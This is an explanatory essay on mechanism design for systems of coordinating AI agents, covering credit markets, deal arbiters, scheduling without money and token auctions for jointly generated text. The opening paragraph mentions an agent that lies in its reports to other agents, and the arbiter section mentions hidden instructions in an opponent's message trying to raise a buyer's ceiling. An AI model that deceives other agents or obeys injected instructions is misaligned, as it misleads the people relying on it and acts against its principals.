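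Agents can also be too trusting. In one test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing reports that overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A carrier's agent that described noisy diesels as quiet might deceive some residents' agents in the same way, even if another source had contradicted it.

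## Which mechanisms suit systems of coordinating AI agents?

The right mechanism for a group of AI agents depends largely on how free their owners are to opt out. A company can order its own departments' agents to take part and accept the result, but an outside supplier's agent can refuse.

Facts about the setting narrow the choice of mechanism. If agents can refuse, each must expect to gain, and a self-financing mechanism may then miss worthwhile deals. If money can't change hands, the mechanism has to reward honesty with something else. If the agents meet repeatedly, future turns can serve as that reward.

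| Can agents refuse? | Can they pay? | Do they meet repeatedly? | Mechanism to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | Expected-externality mechanism, or VCG with the owner keeping the surplus |
| Yes | Yes | No | Posted price or second-best mechanism; a double auction if there are many traders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Athey and Segal's mechanism, if the private figures keep changing |
| No | No | Yes | Credits or virtual accounts |
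| No | No | No | A rule that uses what agents know about one another |
| Yes | No | Either | Exchanges of favours, or decisions that everyone already prefers to the default |

The fourth fact is whether anyone can measure the harm afterwards. If the people harmed can't report their loss beforehand, the official can use liability or a deposit when the harm can be measured later, and otherwise has to charge an estimate.

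### Inside one company, and just outside it

Bergemann and colleagues start from a planning protocol for a retailer's departments. Suppose the sales department wants to stock 100 units and the warehouse wants 60. A coordinating program proposes a quantity, charges sales a price for each extra unit and credits the warehouse with the same price. Each department's agent replies with the quantity that suits it best at that price, after accounting for a penalty for departing from the proposal. The program then adjusts the proposal and the price, and the agents reply again. If each further unit is worth less to a department than the last, the replies converge on the plan with the largest total benefit.

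A company's departments can't refuse to take part, so the mechanism doesn't have to leave each of them better off. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that internal planning can therefore be efficient, truthful and self-financing. By Green and Laffont's theorem, it can't be exactly all three if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. But a company can accept a mechanism in which honesty is each department's best strategy only on average, or it can use VCG and let head office keep the surplus, which costs the company nothing because the money stays inside it.

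An outside supplier can refuse to coordinate, so the participation constraint applies again. If the supplier refuses, the retailer sends its usual orders. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the retailer needs 100 units and can receive them at two depots. The usual orders suit the retailer, but the supplier can reach the second depot more cheaply.

| | Usual orders | Coordinated plan |
|---|---|---|
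| Units to first and second depot | 40 and 60 | 10 and 90 |
| Retailer's cost | $220 | $250 |
| Supplier's cost | $610 | $460 |
| Total | $830 | $710 |

VCG again runs a deficit, here $120, which the retailer has to cover. The supplier pays the $30 that the plan adds to the retailer's costs and keeps the whole saving of $120.

If the retailer adds an activity fee of $50, the supplier pays $80 in total and still gains $70. The supplier would refuse any fee above $120. If the retailer thinks this limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, its most profitable fee is $100, which would lead the supplier to refuse half of the worthwhile plans.

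The retailer can get the same result without asking the supplier for any figures. It posts a price for each plan, equal to its own extra cost plus the fee, and the supplier chooses. The prices for sending 70, 80, 90 or 100 units to the second depot are $60, $70, $80 and $90. Including these prices, the supplier's total costs are $620, $580, $540 and $560, compared with $610 for the usual orders. The supplier picks 90 units because that plan has the lowest total. It is also the efficient plan, because the prices make the supplier bear every cost that its choice imposes on the retailer.

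But the supplier has to trust those prices, and the retailer is both the organiser and a party to the deal. It could claim that the efficient plan costs it an extra $60 instead of $30. Bergemann and colleagues discuss biasing the retailer's figures to collect a larger share, and note that biases other than a flat addition can lead to the wrong plan. Novikov describes a related result by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li. If a seller's most profitable auction takes place in a single round and makes honesty a dominant strategy, the seller can profit from cheating that bidders can't detect.

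Even an honest retailer and supplier count only their own costs. The plan moves 30 units to the second depot, and together they save $4 on each. If the extra traffic there harms the neighbours by more than $4 per unit, the move does more harm than good. Bergemann and colleagues offer a theoretical framework and this small example. They say the protocol has succeeded inside the company, but give no results from outside suppliers.

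### A market that runs on credits

Google allocates several hundred thousand chips for training AI models through a market in which its teams bid credits instead of money (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026, *Quota Marketplace*). Managers give each team an income of credits. Engineers put their jobs in a queue, and an automated bidder calculates how much to bid for them. About once a minute, the system sets a price p for each type of chip, and a team that bids b credits and needs d chips receives d or b/p chips, whichever is smaller.

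Suppose 90 chips are available. One team bids 60 credits but needs only 30 chips, and two teams that could use any number bid 40 and 20. At a price of 1 credit per chip, the teams receive 30, 40 and 20 chips, which uses up the supply. The system charges them for the chips they occupy, so the first team spends only 30 credits. A team that postpones a job until chips are cheaper saves credits for later.

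The price makes each team pay for keeping chips from the others, but a team can still gain by bidding less than it is willing to pay. If the second team bids 30 instead of 40, the price falls to 0.83 and the team gets 36 chips. It saves 10 credits by giving up four chips, or 2.5 credits per chip. In a larger market, one team's bid moves the price less. Sivan and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with one type of chip, that no other allocation would help one team without hurting another, and that the teams' shares are approximately fair.

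In the marketplace, jobs occupied 93% of the chips of one popular type, compared with 75% in a pool of similar size that managers had divided up in advance. Jobs that ran only because chips were idle used 33.5% of capacity in the pre-divided pool and less than 6% in the marketplace. The two pools may have handled different work, so the market may not explain the whole difference.

The marketplace counts a delay to another team in proportion to the credits that team can spend. A team with few credits can save them for an urgent job, but can't show that all its work is valuable. People outside Google have no credits, so the marketplace doesn't count harm to them.

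### An arbiter between strangers

Buyers and sellers in an open market can refuse any deal and may never meet again. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) presents a demonstration in which language-model agents look for deals but ordinary code sets the price. The buyer sets a spending ceiling, and each seller's software submits a secret minimum price, or floor, without letting a language model choose the number. If the floor is no higher than the ceiling, the arbiter sets the price halfway between them. (It uses the seller's list price instead of the ceiling if the list price is lower.)

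For a holiday package listed at $1,050, a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910 give a price of $955. The arbiter holds the money and settles the deal only after the buyer approves it separately.

These rules prevent some failures seen in experiments with AI agents. Under them, an overly agreeable agent can't concede anything, and a hidden instruction in an opponent's message can't raise the ceiling.

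But the arbiter can't check whether the limits are honest. A seller who claims a floor of $980 gets $990 instead of $955, and a buyer who claims a ceiling of $920 pays $915. If both do this, the claimed floor is above the claimed ceiling and a deal worth $90 fails. The rule enforces each side's stated limit, but it is the same split-the-difference game, in which both sides shade their figures in equilibrium.

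Cognizant acknowledges this and warns that the price can reveal private limits. If the buyer was honest, a seller with a floor of $910 who receives $955 can work out that the buyer's ceiling was 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. The seller can use that figure if the two meet again.

With several sellers, the arbiter could do better. Suppose their floors are $910, $940 and $970. The midpoint rule would set prices of $955, $970 and $985, so the first seller could claim a floor of $935 and still have the lowest price, $967.50. If the arbiter instead chose the seller with the lowest floor and paid it the second-lowest floor, the first seller would get $940 for any claim below that. Honesty would then be a dominant strategy for the sellers. The buyer could still gain by lying, because claiming a ceiling of $915 would rule out the other two sellers and reduce the price to $915.

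The arbiter doesn't account for the neighbours who will hear the holiday guests through the wall. Cognizant worries that an arbiter could become a regulatory chokepoint, but that would also make it a convenient place to collect a charge for harm to outsiders. A city could require the arbiter to add $100 to the minimum price of a flat whose guests often disturb the neighbours, which would block this deal. If a sensor can measure the noise, the arbiter could instead hold a deposit until the guests leave.

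### Taking turns without money

Research labs that share a computing cluster often can't pay one another, and if the manager asks each lab to rate its jobs from 1 to 10, every lab will answer 10. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes keeping accounts of how much each agent delays the others.

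In this model, n agents share a server for T rounds. Each round, every agent receives a new job of random value, the server can run one job, and each waiting job expires with probability δ. A job is high-valued if it is in the top 1/n of that agent's own jobs. Each agent reports how many high-valued jobs it has waiting, and the mechanism gives the server to a random agent among those that report at least one.

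For each pair of agents, the mechanism records how one agent's reports change the number of high-valued jobs the other can expect to run. Suppose there are two agents and jobs expire at once, so each agent has a high-valued job half the time. If the first agent reports a job, the second has a 1/4 chance of running one of its own. If the first reports none, the second's chance is 1/2. These average 3/8, so the mechanism adds 1/8 to the first agent's debt when it reports a job and subtracts 1/8 when it doesn't.

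An honest agent's debt therefore averages zero. An agent that claims a job every round owes 10 after 80 rounds. If the limit is 10, the mechanism then makes it report zero whenever its debt exceeds 10, so from that point it can claim a job only about half the time, as often as an honest agent does.

When jobs can wait, a report also affects the queues in later rounds. The mechanism estimates this effect by running two simulations with the same random events, one using the actual report and the other a random honest report. It stops when their queues match or when the simulations take too long. The average computing time per round grows with n² but not with T.

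The mechanism compares each agent's result with its ideal utility, which is the value of running its best T/n jobs. An honest agent can expect at least

λ × (ideal utility) − a loss that grows roughly as √(nT).

This guarantee holds even if all the other agents collude against the agent. If jobs expire at once, the guaranteed share λ is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75% for two agents and never less than about 63%. Over long periods, λ approaches 100% as jobs become more able to wait. Even a planner who knew every queue could not guarantee everyone a larger share for all possible job values.

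The subtracted loss matters in small systems. Job values are at most 1, so with 10 agents and 1,000 rounds, an agent's ideal utility is at most 100. √(nT) is also 100, so the guarantee may be worth nothing. With a million rounds, √(nT) is about 3,200 and the ideal utility can be as high as 100,000. The mechanism is therefore better suited to software that runs many small jobs than to a department that allocates a telescope once a week.

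Lin and colleagues also point out that honesty is safe but not always optimal. An agent with few valuable jobs can gain by reporting fewer jobs than the rule prescribes. The other agents' queues then clear faster, so the server is free more often when that agent does have a valuable job.

The accounts include delays to other agents' high-valued jobs but treat all such jobs alike, so a lab whose best jobs are trivial gets as many turns as one whose best jobs are vital. The theorem also assumes that jobs arrive independently at a steady rate and that their expiry rate is known. The mechanism has no credits through which managers could favour more important work, unlike Google's marketplace, which Lin and colleagues cite as an example of a similar problem. Neither system includes the loss to outsiders waiting for the results.

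### When agents gain from one another's success

A single decision, such as who should lead a project, leaves no later turns to offer as a reward. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies how agents' knowledge of one another can help. If an agent with value v leads the project, it receives v, and every other agent i receives a fraction αᵢ of v, perhaps through a team bonus. Everyone knows these fractions. Each agent also knows its own value and those of its neighbours in a network.

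With two agents, the rule asks each one which of them has the higher value. If they agree, that agent gets the whole project. If each names the other, nobody gets it. If each names itself, agent i gets a share

βᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αⱼ)/(1 − αᵢαⱼ),

and the rest goes to waste. The shares can also be probabilities of getting the whole project.

Suppose the values are 9 and 6 and both fractions are 1/2, so each share is 1/3. If both agents claim the project, the agent with 9 gets 4 (3 from its own share and 1 from the other's), which is more than the 3 it would get by conceding. It also prefers to claim if the other agent concedes, so it always claims. The agent with 6 would then get 3.5 by contesting and 4.5 by conceding, so it concedes.

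In a larger group, two agents who know everyone's values can apply a version of this rule, naming another agent if that agent's value is higher than both of theirs. Makihara proves that at least two such agents are necessary for the rule to work whatever the agents believe about one another. One is enough if agents never make a report when another report would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A company could set this up by giving two supervising agents access to all the other agents' records.

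The threat of waste works because everyone benefits when somebody gets the project. It would not work for night deliveries, because the residents would be glad if there were none.

The rule also counts only the recipient's own value, although the benefit to others can matter more. If the first agent receives 0.9 of the second's value and the second receives 0.1 of the first's, giving the project to the first agent, who values it at 9, is worth 9.9 in total, while giving it to the second, who values it at 8, is worth 15.2. Makihara shows that no rule can reliably choose the largest total by this strict standard unless every agent knows every other agent's value. People outside the group don't count under either goal. These results are all theorems that assume no two agents have exactly the same value.

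### Competitors that train models together

Companies that pool their data can each train a better model, but they also help their rivals. In *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed that a platform train the models and charge each company exactly what it gains by taking part.

Suppose two firms could build models that score 60 and 50 on their own, and pooling their data would give each a model that scores 80. Each point is worth $1 to the firm that has it and costs the rival $0.40. If they work separately, the first firm gets $60 − $20 = $40 and the second gets $50 − $24 = $26. If they pool their data, each gets $80 − $32 = $48. The platform charges the first firm its gain of $8 and the second its gain of $22, so it collects the entire $30 gain from pooling.

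A firm doesn't gain by hiding data. If the first firm hides enough that its own model appears to score only 55, the platform assumes it would have 55 − 20 = 35 alone, and charges it enough to leave it with 35. This relies on the platform checking the data. The analysis assumes that a firm can withhold data or add useless records, but can't pass off poor data as good.

The scheme is voluntary only in a limited sense, because in a market of three firms, one that refuses may face two rivals that improve their models without it. It may therefore join and still end up worse off than if the platform had never existed, like the buyers in the nuclear-weapons auction. Chen and colleagues also find that in a slowly growing market, where better models mainly move customers from one firm to another, there may be no mechanism that is truthful, voluntary, efficient and free of deficits.

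The calculation includes rivals' lost profits but not the effects on customers. In the simplest version of the theory, if a better model would cost a firm's rivals more than it earns the firm, the efficient rule is to withhold it, even if customers would gain far more than the rivals lose.

### Several models writing one text

From 2023, researchers also applied mechanism design to the text that trained models write, as Novikov describes. Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced the token auction, in which several parties bid for influence over a text that their language models write together. For each token (a word or part of a word), party i's model gives a probability distribution pᵢ over the possible tokens, and the party bids bᵢ. The mechanism averages the distributions, weighted by the bids, and draws the next token from the result.

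Suppose a ferry company's model always wants the next word to be "ferry", and a railway's model always wants "train". With bids of 3 and 1, the text recommends the ferry with probability 3/4. Let D(b) be the total difference between the averaged probabilities and party i's own when it bids b. The party pays

½ ∫₀^bᵢ [D(b) − D(bᵢ)] db.

The ferry company pays ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64, and the railway pays about 0.11.

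Honest bidding is possible only if a higher bid always moves the text towards what the bidder wants. Averaging the probabilities meets this condition, but multiplying them together with the bids as exponents does not.

Some later designs account for more than the next token. In *Token-Level Advertising* (2026), advertisers report how much they expect the rest of the text to be worth to them. The mechanism charges an advertiser when a new token raises that value and pays the advertiser when a token lowers it. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies mechanism design to generated images.

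In the basic token auction, a traveller who would be better off taking the train makes no bid, and neither company loses anything if the advice is bad. Several proposals are designed to protect readers without asking them to report anything. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a model to balance value to advertisers against the user's experience, but meets the usual incentive conditions only approximately. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes unsponsored content and aims to balance revenue against fidelity to the output. But changing one word, such as the name of a medicine, could do a lot of harm even if the rest of the text stays the same.

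*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes a mechanism that adjusts the model's internal activity instead of inserting words, and claims that it keeps honest bidding optimal while limiting how much users lose. The limit protects users from the worst answers, but doesn't weigh their loss against the advertisers' gain. If the limit were $5 per answer, a change that cost the user $4 and earned the advertiser $1 would still go ahead.

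When participants want to agree on a text instead of selling something, the designer can leave out the auction. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) searches for a statement that is fair to all participants, without using bids or payments. Rich participants can't buy more influence, but there are also no payments to discourage participants from exaggerating their objections. People whose views no participant represents still have no say in the statement.
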